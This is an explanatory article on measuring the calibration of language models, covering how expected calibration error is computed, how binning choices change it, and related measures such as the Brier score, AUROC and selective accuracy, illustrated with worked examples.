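# Expected calibration error for language models, and how to define the probability of an answer that can be worded in many ways

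## What calibration is and why it matters for trusting an answer

Calibration is how closely a predictor's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to a language model if a number can represent its confidence in an answer. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

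Calibration is harder to assess for language models than for rain forecasts. A language model writes free text and can word the same answer in many ways, so it is often unclear which probability should count as its confidence. A definition can start from the probabilities the model produces.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes a score, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

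P(token) = exp(score of that token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. After the words "The capital of France is", "Paris" might have most of the probability, with small amounts on "a", "the" and thousands of other continuations. The software running the model picks either the most probable token or a random one, drawn in proportion to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

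An answer of twenty tokens comes with at least twenty probability distributions, each depending on the tokens before it. None of them directly gives the probability that the answer is correct.

### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence, in the sense that matters here, is the number between 0 and 1 that stands for the model's probability that its answer is correct. The definition leaves open where the number comes from. It may be a token probability, or a figure that the model writes out when a user asks how sure it is. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

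P(correct | confidence = p) = p

The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula requires that a fraction p of all answers with confidence p be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, uses ten predictions at 0.7. Calibration requires seven of them to be right, and a model that gets only four right is overconfident at that level. A model that got nine right would look underconfident, although ten answers are far too few to be sure.

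Calibration is a property of a group of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong, and neither outcome refutes a confidence of 0.7. It also depends on which questions are in the group. Suppose half of a model's answers at 0.9 confidence are about geography and 98% of them are right, while the other half are about medicine and 82% are right. Overall, 90% are right, so the formula holds at 0.9, but a user who asks only about medicine gets wrong answers nearly twice as often as the confidence implies. A calibration result therefore means little without the name of the test set it came from.

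### Multiple choice, the simplest case

In a multiple-choice question, a single token can carry the whole answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models questions such as who the first president of the United States was. They listed the options as (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson, and ended the text with the word "Answer:". The model has to supply only a letter, and its output directly gives the probability of each letter.

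In an invented example, a model gives A a probability of 0.02, B 0.72 and C 0.06. The remaining 0.20 is on tokens that are not options, perhaps the first word of a full sentence. Dividing each letter's probability by their total, 0.80, gives 0.025 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.075 for C. The model's answer is B, with a confidence of 0.90.

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) likewise uses the probability of the option letter to estimate the probability of the option, and points out that many tasks can be rewritten as multiple-choice questions.

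It may seem odd that this number should have anything to do with truth. A token probability is a prediction about text, and plenty of text is wrong. The link comes from training. For each token in the training text the model incurs a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Take a class of two-option questions on which the letter that the model favours is the next token 60% of the time. If the model puts probability q on that letter and 1 − q on the other, its average penalty is

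−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

If one of two possible next tokens appears 60% of the time and a model gives it probability q, the model's average log penalty is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is about 0.98 at q = 0.9 and reaches its minimum, about 0.67, at q = 0.6. Training that lowers the penalty therefore pushes the model's probability towards the real frequency. When the text is an exam followed by its answer key, the next letter is usually the correct answer, so training also pushes the probability of each letter towards how often it is correct.

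None of this guarantees that a given model is calibrated. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), there is strong evidence that base models, which are trained only to predict text, typically have calibrated next-token probabilities. Further training on instructions, preferences or rewards changes these probabilities, and the argument above no longer applies to them.

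Rescaling makes the options' probabilities add up to 1 even when none of the options is right, so the confidence is relative to the list. Kadavath and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell markedly, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely. Comparing a few concrete candidates is evidently easier than judging whether any of them is true. Rescaling also hides how much probability the letters had to begin with. If the three letters together had only a tenth of the total probability, the confidence describes something the model would seldom write.

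### What calibration is for: a threshold in numbers

Suppose an insurance company uses a model to answer customers' questions. The system sends an answer directly to the customer if the model's confidence is at least 0.9, and otherwise passes the question to an employee. In one month, 1,000 answers meet this threshold. For simplicity, assume each has a confidence of exactly 0.9.

If answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, 100 of the 1,000 answers sent to customers are wrong. If they are right only 60% of the time, 400 are wrong. The system reports the same confidences, uses the same threshold and sends the same 1,000 answers in both cases. The employee sees only the questions that fall below the threshold, so nobody checks the 300 extra wrong answers.

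The threshold is only appropriate if the confidence is accurate. Suppose the employee costs 5 dollars a question and makes no mistakes, and a wrong answer costs 50 dollars to fix. An unchecked answer with probability p of being right then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 50 dollars. This is below 5 dollars only when p is above 0.9, so the threshold is 0.9. If the true probability is 0.6, each unchecked answer costs 20 dollars on average. The month's 1,000 answers then cost 20,000 dollars, while the employee could have handled them all for 5,000.

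Underconfidence also wastes money. Answers that have a confidence of 0.7 but are right 95% of the time go to the employee at 5 dollars each, although sending them out would have cost 2.50 dollars each on average.

In medicine, where the stakes are higher, Guo and colleagues describe a diagnosis network that should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note more generally that decisions based on a model's probabilities are reliable only to the extent that those probabilities are calibrated. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the patients to whom it assigns a 70% chance of a disease should have it.

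Miscalibration does much less harm once somebody has measured it. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) mentions a common suggestion that if a forecaster's "30 percent" comes true 20% of the time, we should read the 30 as 20. The insurance company could likewise treat 0.9 as 0.6 and send those questions to the employee.

Good calibration is not enough to make a model useful. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) define a well-calibrated forecaster as one whose predictions can be accepted "at face value", and give the example of a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely.

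A model can fail in the same way. Two models could each answer 10,000 of the company's questions and get 70% right. The first has a confidence of 0.7 in every answer. The second has a confidence of 0.95 in half of its answers and 0.45 in the rest, and these match its actual accuracy in each half. Both models are calibrated and equally accurate. With the first, all 10,000 questions go to the employee. With the second, 5,000 answers are sent without going to the employee, and about 250 of them are wrong. DeGroot and Fienberg call the quality that separates these models refinement. Roughly, the more refined of two calibrated forecasters is the one whose probabilities lie closer to 0 and 1. Calibration lets the company predict the error rate among answers above a confidence threshold, but the number of answers above it depends on refinement.

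### From weather forecasts to language models

The idea of calibration developed in meteorology. The US National Weather Service began to attach probabilities of rain to its public forecasts nationwide in 1965, partly to give users what they need for rational decisions under uncertainty, according to *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973). *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded that forecasters could produce such probabilities reliably, and Dawid and DeGroot and Fienberg supplied much of the theory in the early 1980s. In machine learning, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) proposed a way to correct the probabilities of two-way classifiers, and Guo and colleagues credit it as the source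 of the ECE. Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become worse calibrated as they became more accurate. On one set of images, an old 5-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, whereas a newer 110-layer network was right more often but much too confident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families stayed fairly well calibrated even on data unlike their training data. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) had already studied the calibration of language models, using multiple-choice questions and questions whose answer is a phrase in a given passage. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that their largest models were well calibrated on questions with lettered options, and in 2025 Nakkiran and colleagues studied calibration for the meaning of free-text answers.

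### What every measurement needs

Measuring any predictor's calibration requires an answer, a confidence in that answer, and a verdict on whether it is right. For rain, the verdict depends on whether the official gauge has collected at least 0.01 inch. But when Murphy and Winkler gave a questionnaire to almost 700 Weather Service forecasters, different forecasters preferred different definitions of "precipitation", often departing from the official one.

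Multiple-choice questions provide what we need to measure calibration. The model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability, its confidence is that probability rescaled so that the probabilities of all the options sum to 1, and the answer key shows whether the answer is correct. Without listed options, the model may reply "Paris" or "It's Paris", and we have to decide whether these count as the same answer before we can measure its confidence.

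## Computing expected calibration error step by step

The calculation uses only two numbers for each answer: a confidence between 0 and 1, and a score of 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. The arithmetic is the same wherever the confidences came from, but their source greatly affects what the result means.

The definition of calibration applies to answers with exactly the same confidence, but often only one answer has a given confidence, such as 0.83. ECE therefore pools answers with similar confidences.

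### The calculation

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and put each answer into the bin that contains its confidence.
2. In each bin, compute the mean confidence and the accuracy.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two, which is the bin's gap.
4. Multiply the gap by the bin's share of all answers.
5. Add up the results.

If bin b holds n_b of the n answers, with mean confidence conf_b and accuracy acc_b, then

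ECE = sum over all bins b of (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Guo and colleagues use this formula with bins of equal width. In pseudocode:

```
input: conf[1..n], right[1..n] (each 1 or 0), number of bins M
ece = 0
for m = 1 to M:
    B = all i with (m-1)/M < conf[i] <= m/M   # first bin also takes conf = 0
    if B is empty: skip to the next m
    mean_conf = average of conf[i] for i in B
    accuracy  = average of right[i] for i in B
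    ece = ece + (size of B / n) * |accuracy - mean_conf|
return ece
```

Each interval here includes its upper edge, so a confidence of exactly 0.9 goes into the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. This choice can matter because language models that write out their confidence often give round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick gave a confidence of exactly 90 out of 100 for 35.6% of its answers. A program that includes the lower edge instead would put those answers in the next bin up.

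The table below shows the calculation for 100 invented answers, using ten bins of width 0.1. Six of the bins are empty and add nothing to the sum.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 30 | 0.85 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
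| 0.9–1.0 | 40 | 0.95 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| Total | 100 | 0.84 | 72 | 0.72 | | 0.130 |

The ECE is 0.130, so the typical answer sits in a bin whose confidence and accuracy are about 13 percentage points apart.

We can get the same figure by counting answers. Multiplying each bin's mean confidence by its size gives the number of right answers we would expect if the model were calibrated: 5.5, 15, 25.5 and 38. The actual numbers are 6, 13, 21 and 32. The absolute differences are 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 6, which add up to 13 out of 100 answers. Only the last row matters to the insurance company that sends out every answer with a confidence of at least 0.9. It would expect 2 wrong answers among those 40 but get 8.

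### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The table gives four points: (0.55, 0.60), (0.75, 0.65), (0.85, 0.70) and (0.95, 0.80). A calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The first point is slightly above the diagonal, so the model is underconfident in that bin. The other three are below it, so the model is overconfident in those bins. The vertical distance from each point to the diagonal is that bin's gap.

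The reliability diagram shows the direction of each bin's error, which ECE discards by taking absolute values. But as Guo and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how many answers are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent three answers or three thousand. Their paper puts a histogram of the confidences above each diagram to show how the answers are distributed.

Some papers plot each bin's accuracy at the centre of the bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends plotting it at the bin's mean confidence instead, because answers can cluster at one end of a bin. If every answer in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 has a confidence of 0.99 and 99% of them are right, a point at 0.95 would make a calibrated model look underconfident.

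### The largest gap, squared gaps and a single bin

We could also summarize the four gaps in the table with the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap, here 0.15. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. But one bin determines the result, even if that bin holds only a few answers.

The root-mean-square version squares each gap, takes the weighted average and then takes the square root:

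√(0.1 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.15²) = √0.018 ≈ 0.134

Squaring gives larger gaps more influence, so the root-mean-square figure is always at least as large as the ECE, though it can't exceed the largest gap. It is close to the ECE here because 70 of the 100 answers are in bins with the same gap. If the same ECE came from a gap of 0.65 in a fifth of the answers and no gap in the rest, the root-mean-square figure would be about 0.29.

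Absolute gaps are easier to interpret, since the result is the average gap in percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues report both absolute and squared gaps, and call the squared version better founded but less common. Lane cites tests on synthetic data in which the squared version was better at detecting miscalibration. The squared version is also one part of the Brier score, described below.

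Putting all 100 answers into a single bin gives a mean confidence of 0.84, an accuracy of 0.72 and a gap of 0.12. This is lower than the ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel. The lowest bin has 0.5 more correct answers than its confidences imply, and the other bins together have 12.5 fewer. Merging the bins leaves a net shortfall of 12 answers out of 100, whereas the ECE adds the two differences to get 13 out of 100, or 0.13.

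Far more error than this can cancel out in a single bin. If a model is 20 points overconfident on half of its answers and 20 points underconfident on the other half, the single-bin figure is 0. The signed difference is still worth reporting because it shows the overall direction of the error. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' calibration, reports it next to the ECE as a "calibration gap", which is positive for overconfidence. For the table, the gap is +0.12.

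### Equal-width or equal-count bins

Bins of equal width have the same edges for every model and data set. With ten bins, the last one always covers confidences from 0.9 to 1.0, which is convenient if a system acts on a threshold of 0.9. *LitCab* (2023), which proposes a way to improve language models' calibration, uses ten equal-width bins, as does *ConfidenceBench*.

Answers rarely spread evenly across bins of equal width. In a question with four options whose probabilities add up to 1, the most probable option must have at least 0.25, so the bins from 0 to 0.2 are always empty. A strong model also has few answers with confidence just above 0.25. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives this as its reason for sorting the answers by confidence and dividing them into bins with equal numbers of answers. If the data set is large enough, every bin then has enough answers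 for a reasonable estimate of its accuracy.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the benchmark suite HELM, uses ten equal-count bins by default. So do Kadavath and colleagues, and so does *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023), a study of when a question-answering system should decline to answer. Equal-count bins all have the same weight, so the ECE is the plain average of the gaps. The plain average is wrong for equal-width bins like the four in the table. It comes to 0.1125 there, because it gives the 10 answers in the lowest bin as much weight as the 40 in the highest.

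Where answers are sparse, an equal-count bin may have to cover a wide range of confidences to collect enough answers, and errors inside it can cancel. Merging the two lowest bins in the table gives bins of 30, 30 and 40 answers, which is close to equal. The merged bin has 19 right answers where the confidences imply 20.5. Merging hides the underconfidence at 0.55 and lowers the ECE from 0.130 to 0.120.

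Repeated confidence values also make equal-count bins harder to use. In Dai and Wang's study, the three most common confidences made up between 78% and 92% of each model's answers. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 42% of its answers, enough to fill four of ten equal-count bins. Which of those answers go into which bin depends on how the program breaks ties, which may just be by their order in the file. If the file lists easy questions first, the four bins can have very different accuracies at the same confidence. Shuffling the answers before sorting removes this pattern, but keeping identical confidences in one bin seems cleaner, even though it makes the bins unequal in size.

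Lane cites research showing that equal-count bins give a less biased estimate than equal-width bins, so they are a reasonable default for confidences that vary continuously. When a model's confidences are only a few round numbers, it is simplest to give each number its own bin.

### How many bins

Most studies of language models use ten bins and some use fifteen, mostly by convention. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin if there are too few bins, but adding too many leaves only a handful of answers in each, so the measured accuracy is off by chance.

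On a fixed set of answers, splitting a bin can raise the ECE but can't lower it. In the extreme case, each answer has its own bin, and every bin's accuracy is 0 or 1. If each answer in the table has the mean confidence of its original bin, the ECE with 100 bins is 0.334. Most of that isn't due to miscalibration. With one answer per bin, even a perfectly calibrated model that was 70% confident in everything would score 0.42, because a right answer is 0.3 away from its confidence and a wrong one is 0.7 away.

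ECE can change substantially with the number of bins. In an example from Pavlovic, nine predictions about pictures of cats, dogs and toads give an ECE of 0.104 with five equal-width bins and 0.176 with ten.

There are several rules for choosing the number:

- Chatterjee and Barber show that, without assumptions about the data, the binned error can only be estimated reliably if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. They cite a proposal to make it proportional to the cube root of the number of answers.
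- *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* uses Sturges' rule, which takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers, adds 1 and rounds up. For the study's 1,000 questions this gives 11 bins.
- *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) lets the data decide. Its method, called ECE-sweep, keeps adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, on the assumption that higher confidence should go with higher accuracy.

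If the constant of proportionality is 1, the first two rules nearly agree for 1,000 answers, where the cube root is 10, but they give 46 and 18 bins for 100,000 answers. Lane also describes a study that chose the number of bins by cross-validation, testing each choice on data held out from the fit, and arrived at 14 bins for 5,000 data points. Ten to twenty bins therefore seems sensible for test sets of a few thousand questions.

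ECE can also be computed without bins. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version that, at each confidence level, gives more weight to answers with nearby confidence than to distant ones. This still requires choosing a bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. They use 0.05, so the result behaves roughly like an ECE with bins of that width.

### The chosen answer or every option

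For a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each option, and we have to decide which options to count. Guo and colleagues count only the most probable option, which is the one the model chooses. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.025, 0.90 and 0.075, this gives one pair, with a confidence of 0.90. Counting every option gives three pairs, and the verdict for each is whether that option is correct.

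Kadavath and colleagues use different sets of probabilities for their calibration charts and their ECE. The charts, which are reliability diagrams, include the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong, sorted into ten equal-count bins. The ECE follows convention and includes only the most probable option, which they note gives a larger figure than including every option. Readers therefore can't work out the ECE from one of the charts, even if its points lie close to the diagonal.

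Counting every option, rather than only the most probable one, can lower the ECE. Suppose a model always gives one of three options a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. The top option is correct 80% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Counting only the top option gives an ECE of 0.10. Counting all three gives (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.067, for the same model and questions. An option with a low probability that is rarely correct adds only a small absolute gap, even when the relative error is large. For example, an option with a probability of 0.001 that is correct 1% of the time is ten times likelier than the model's estimate, but its gap is only 0.009.

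Counting only the chosen answer's probability is suitable when a system uses only that answer. The other probabilities matter when somebody will act on them. For example, a doctor may order a test because of a 10% chance of a dangerous disease, even if a harmless one is far more likely, so the 10% needs to be accurate. Counting every option also produces more data from the same questions, although the probabilities for each question aren't independent because they have to add up to 1. Free-text answers have no list of options, so studies generally have to use the chosen answer.

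### Why scores from different papers don't compare

These choices affect ECE and can change the ranking of two models. Dai and Wang computed ECE with ten equal-width bins and again with ten equal-count bins, using the same answers to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Switching to equal-count bins lowered GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.051 and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 0.115 to 0.078, but GPT-5.2 had the lower ECE both times.

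GPT-5.2 is better calibrated than LLaMA-4-Maverick under either rule. But if one paper reported 0.082 for GPT-5.2 under one rule and another reported 0.078 for LLaMA-4-Maverick under the other, a reader who compared the two scores would conclude the opposite. The score also depends on the number of bins. With equal-width bins, GPT-5.2 scores 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20.

Comparing ECEs within one study is usually safer than comparing them across studies, because the same binning rule applies to every result. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compared a model's original confidences with two corrected versions under five binning rules. The ECE of the original confidences ranged from 0.133 with five equal-width bins to 0.156 with twenty. Under all five rules, the original confidences had the highest ECE and the same correction had the lowest,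 because the differences between the methods were larger than the effect of the bins. When two models differ by only 0.01, a different binning rule could change which one has the lower ECE.

Even a stated rule may not be enough to reproduce a number. The appendix of *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* gives its formula for finite data without the absolute value, presumably by mistake, since its definition for infinite data includes it. The formula as printed gives 0.12 for our table instead of 0.130, because overconfident and underconfident bins partly cancel. The safest way to compare models from different papers is to get the original pairs of confidences and verdicts and recompute both scores with one program, provided the models answered the same questions.

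### Calibration of individual tokens

Some versions of ECE apply to the model's next-token probabilities rather than to whole answers. At each position in a text, the model's prediction is a token, which counts as correct if it matches the token that came next. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) computed this kind of score for translation models, using the most probable token at each position.

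The less probable tokens matter as well, because a language model sometimes picks them. But the translation study calls it "incorrect" and "not informative" to include them by treating every probability as a separate prediction. One reason is that with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, almost all the probabilities are close to 0 and almost all of those tokens don't appear. Averaged over every probability, the ECE could never exceed 0.00002, however bad the model was.

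Computing a separate score for each token and averaging those is not practical either. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, looked at a test set of 5,000 sentences and found that 30% of the tokens in the vocabulary never occurred, and another 41% occurred at most ten times. Their alternative, Full-ECE, pools all tokens into shared bins according to their probability. In each bin it compares how many of the tokens actually came next with how many the probabilities predicted. It then adds up the differences and divides by the number of positions in the text:

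Full-ECE = sum over all bins of |actual occurrences − predicted occurrences| / number of positions

Dividing by the number of positions, rather than the far larger number of probabilities, avoids the dilution. Full-ECE was also fairly stable when the number of bins changed. As Liu and colleagues varied it from 5 to 500, the standard deviation of Full-ECE was about 8% of its mean for two GPT models, compared with 41% and 45% for the average of separate token scores. Full-ECE also fell steadily during the training of Baichuan-2 7B, an open model.

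A low Full-ECE means that the model assigns appropriate probabilities to text, including text that repeats a common misconception. Many tokens in an ordinary answer also affect only its wording, not whether it is correct. A model's token-level and answer-level scores can therefore differ widely, so neither can replace the other.

### What a perfect score can hide

Of the 100 answers in the table, 72 are right. If the model had given every answer a confidence of 0.72, they would all be in one bin with a mean confidence and accuracy of 0.72, and the ECE would be 0. Like the constant rain forecast, these confidences would be calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can produce the same result by replacing every confidence with that accuracy. Here, doing so would lower the ECE from 0.130 to 0 but remove the little information the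 original confidences contained.

Other measures can catch this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the verdict, so lower is better:

Brier score = average of (confidence − verdict)²

It needs no bins. (Its original definition adds the squared errors for both outcomes, "right" and "wrong", which doubles the figure.) To see what it measures, take a group of answers that all have confidence c, of which a fraction a is right. The right ones each contribute (1 − c)² and the wrong ones c², so the average is

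a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second depends only on the group's accuracy, and is smallest when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. It measures refinement, which the constant forecaster lacks. If we take each answer's confidence to be its bin's mean, the calibration part for the table is 0.0180, the square of the root-mean-square error computed above. The refinement part is 0.1965, and the total is 0.2145.

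Lane describes a common three-part version, which writes refinement as uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is the Brier score from giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy, here 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. Resolution is the improvement from sorting the answers into groups with different accuracies, here only 0.0051. When every answer has a different confidence, these parts also require bins, and combining them then gives only approximately the Brier score.

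AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence sorts right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table has 72 × 28 = 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,203 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.60.

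Selective accuracy is closer to how people use confidence. It is the accuracy on the answers the model is most confident in, and coverage is the fraction of questions those answers make up. At 40% coverage, the model in the table answers the 40 questions in its top bin and gets 80% right. At 70% coverage, it also answers those in the next bin and gets 76% right overall. At full coverage, it gets 72% right.

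The next table compares these measures for four sets of 100 answers, each with 72 right. The third row replaces each confidence in the original table with the accuracy of its bin. A real correction has to be tested on new answers, because testing it on the same ones makes the result look too good. The last row shows a model that better separates right answers from wrong ones. It has a confidence of 0.90 in 60 answers, 54 of them right, and 0.45 in the other 40, 18 of them right.

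| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 0.130 | 0.2145 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Always 0.72 | 0 | 0.2016 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Original table, corrected | 0 | 0.1965 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Better sorting | 0 | 0.1530 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

Three of the four have a perfect ECE, although they differ greatly in usefulness. The Brier score separates them, but it also ranks the constant 0.72 above the original confidences, because the original model's miscalibration worsens its score more than its slight ability to sort answers improves it. Since miscalibration is much easier to correct than poor sorting, this ranking could lead someone to discard the more useful model. Reporting the calibration and sorting parts of the score separately avoids this problem.

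AUROC and selective accuracy are the same in the first and third rows because correcting the confidences didn't change their order. Both measures depend only on that order, so they can't detect miscalibration. For example, halving every confidence would leave both unchanged.

Low ECE can come with poor sorting in real models too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Confidence that the models wrote out had the lowest ECE, 0.033 with ten bins, but was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among ten sampled answers had the highest ECE, 0.068, but it had twice the resolution of written-out confidence (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

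ECE and AUROC sometimes agree. In Dai and Wang's study of six models, averaged over three data sets, models with lower ECE always had an equal or higher AUROC. GPT-5.2 was best on both, with an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.88, and Qwen3-30B was worst on both, with an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.74. But there is no mathematical reason for the two to move together, so it makes sense to report both.

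Studies report selective accuracy in several forms. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* gives the accuracy on the most confident 10% of answers and the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* reports how many questions a system can answer while staying at least 80% accurate. *LitCab* reports both accuracy at a given coverage and coverage at a given accuracy.

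Coverage at a required accuracy may be the most useful figure for the insurance company. The company can choose a threshold by testing the model on past questions, and that threshold works on similar new questions even if the confidences are badly calibrated. But a single threshold isn't enough when the stakes differ from one question to the next. The company's threshold of 0.9 assumed that a mistake costs 50 dollars, and if a mistake costs 500 dollars, the threshold should be 0.99. To set a different threshold for each question, the company needs confidences that it can read as probabilities.

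## How binning distorts the result, and how to check it

The 100 invented answers in the table have an ECE of 0.130. We want to know the model's true calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy at each exact confidence value, over an unlimited supply of similar questions. Bins with few answers make ECE higher than this true error, and bins that cover a wide range of confidences can make it lower.

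### Why a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with a confidence of 0.8. On average 16 of them will be right, but the probability of exactly 16 is only 22%, and any other number leaves a gap between accuracy and confidence. If one such bin has 15 right answers and another has 17, their gaps of −0.05 and +0.05 don't cancel, because ECE uses absolute values.

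We can work out how large this effect is. If each of n answers has probability p of being right, the accuracy of the bin varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Unless n is very small, the variation roughly follows a normal distribution, whose average distance from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The expected gap is therefore about

√(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

At p = 0.8, this gap is about 0.07 for 20 answers and 0.02 for 200. ECE averages these gaps, so it doesn't shrink as we add bins. The next table gives the average ECE for a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all near 0.8 and whose bins hold equal numbers of answers.

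| Answers in the test | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

Some published scores are no larger than a perfectly calibrated model could get by chance. In the comparison of confidence signals on 842 questions, written-out confidence had an ECE of 0.033 with ten bins. If that score was computed from 842 answers, 28% of them right, a perfectly calibrated model could score nearly 0.04. The result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, and we can't tell from it how far from perfect the model is.

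Chance adds less to the score of a badly calibrated model than to that of a well-calibrated one. Suppose 20 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and a true accuracy of 0.8. The measured gap will average about 0.11, only slightly more than the real 0.10, because the measured accuracy rarely exceeds 0.9. A calibrated model with the same accuracy has a real gap of 0 but an average measured gap of about 0.07, so the real difference of 0.10 between the two models shrinks to about 0.04.

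### Measuring the bias with synthetic test sets

Measuring an estimator's bias requires the true calibration error, which can't be known from real data. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) therefore built synthetic test sets with a known error. They fitted two curves to the outputs of each of ten trained image classifiers, one for the distribution of confidences and one for how accuracy depends on confidence. Together the curves determine the true error. They then drew 1,000 test sets of a given size from the curves, computed the calibration error of each, and subtracted the true error from the average to get the bias. They used the root-mean-square version of calibration error, with 15 bins for the standard estimator.

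The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, as the calculation above predicts. Equal-count bins gave less bias than equal-width bins on all three image data sets. Image classifiers are usually very confident, so most answers fall in the top equal-width bin and the lower bins hold very few.

Roelofs and colleagues found that their own method, ECE-sweep, which chooses the number of bins from the data, was the least biased overall. Its average absolute bias was 0.347, evidently in percentage points, against 0.504 for a debiased estimator with equal-count bins. But when they set the true error to zero and kept realistic confidences, the debiased estimator did better. The best choice therefore depends on how well calibrated the model is, which is unknown before measuring it.

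The bias can also lead people to choose the wrong method for correcting a classifier's confidences. Roelofs and colleagues compared three such methods on each of the ten classifiers. Selecting by standard ECE gave the best method for three classifiers, and selecting by ECE-sweep gave it for seven.

They also simulated how often a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect miscalibration. Detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points were reliably detectable. Many test sets for language models have about 500 to a few thousand questions, so a difference of one or two points between models means little without further evidence.

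### Errors that cancel inside a bin

The opposite problem remains even with unlimited data. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, all of which fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 100 | 97 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| 0.88 | 100 | 73 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Whole bin | 200 | 170 | 0.85 | 0 |

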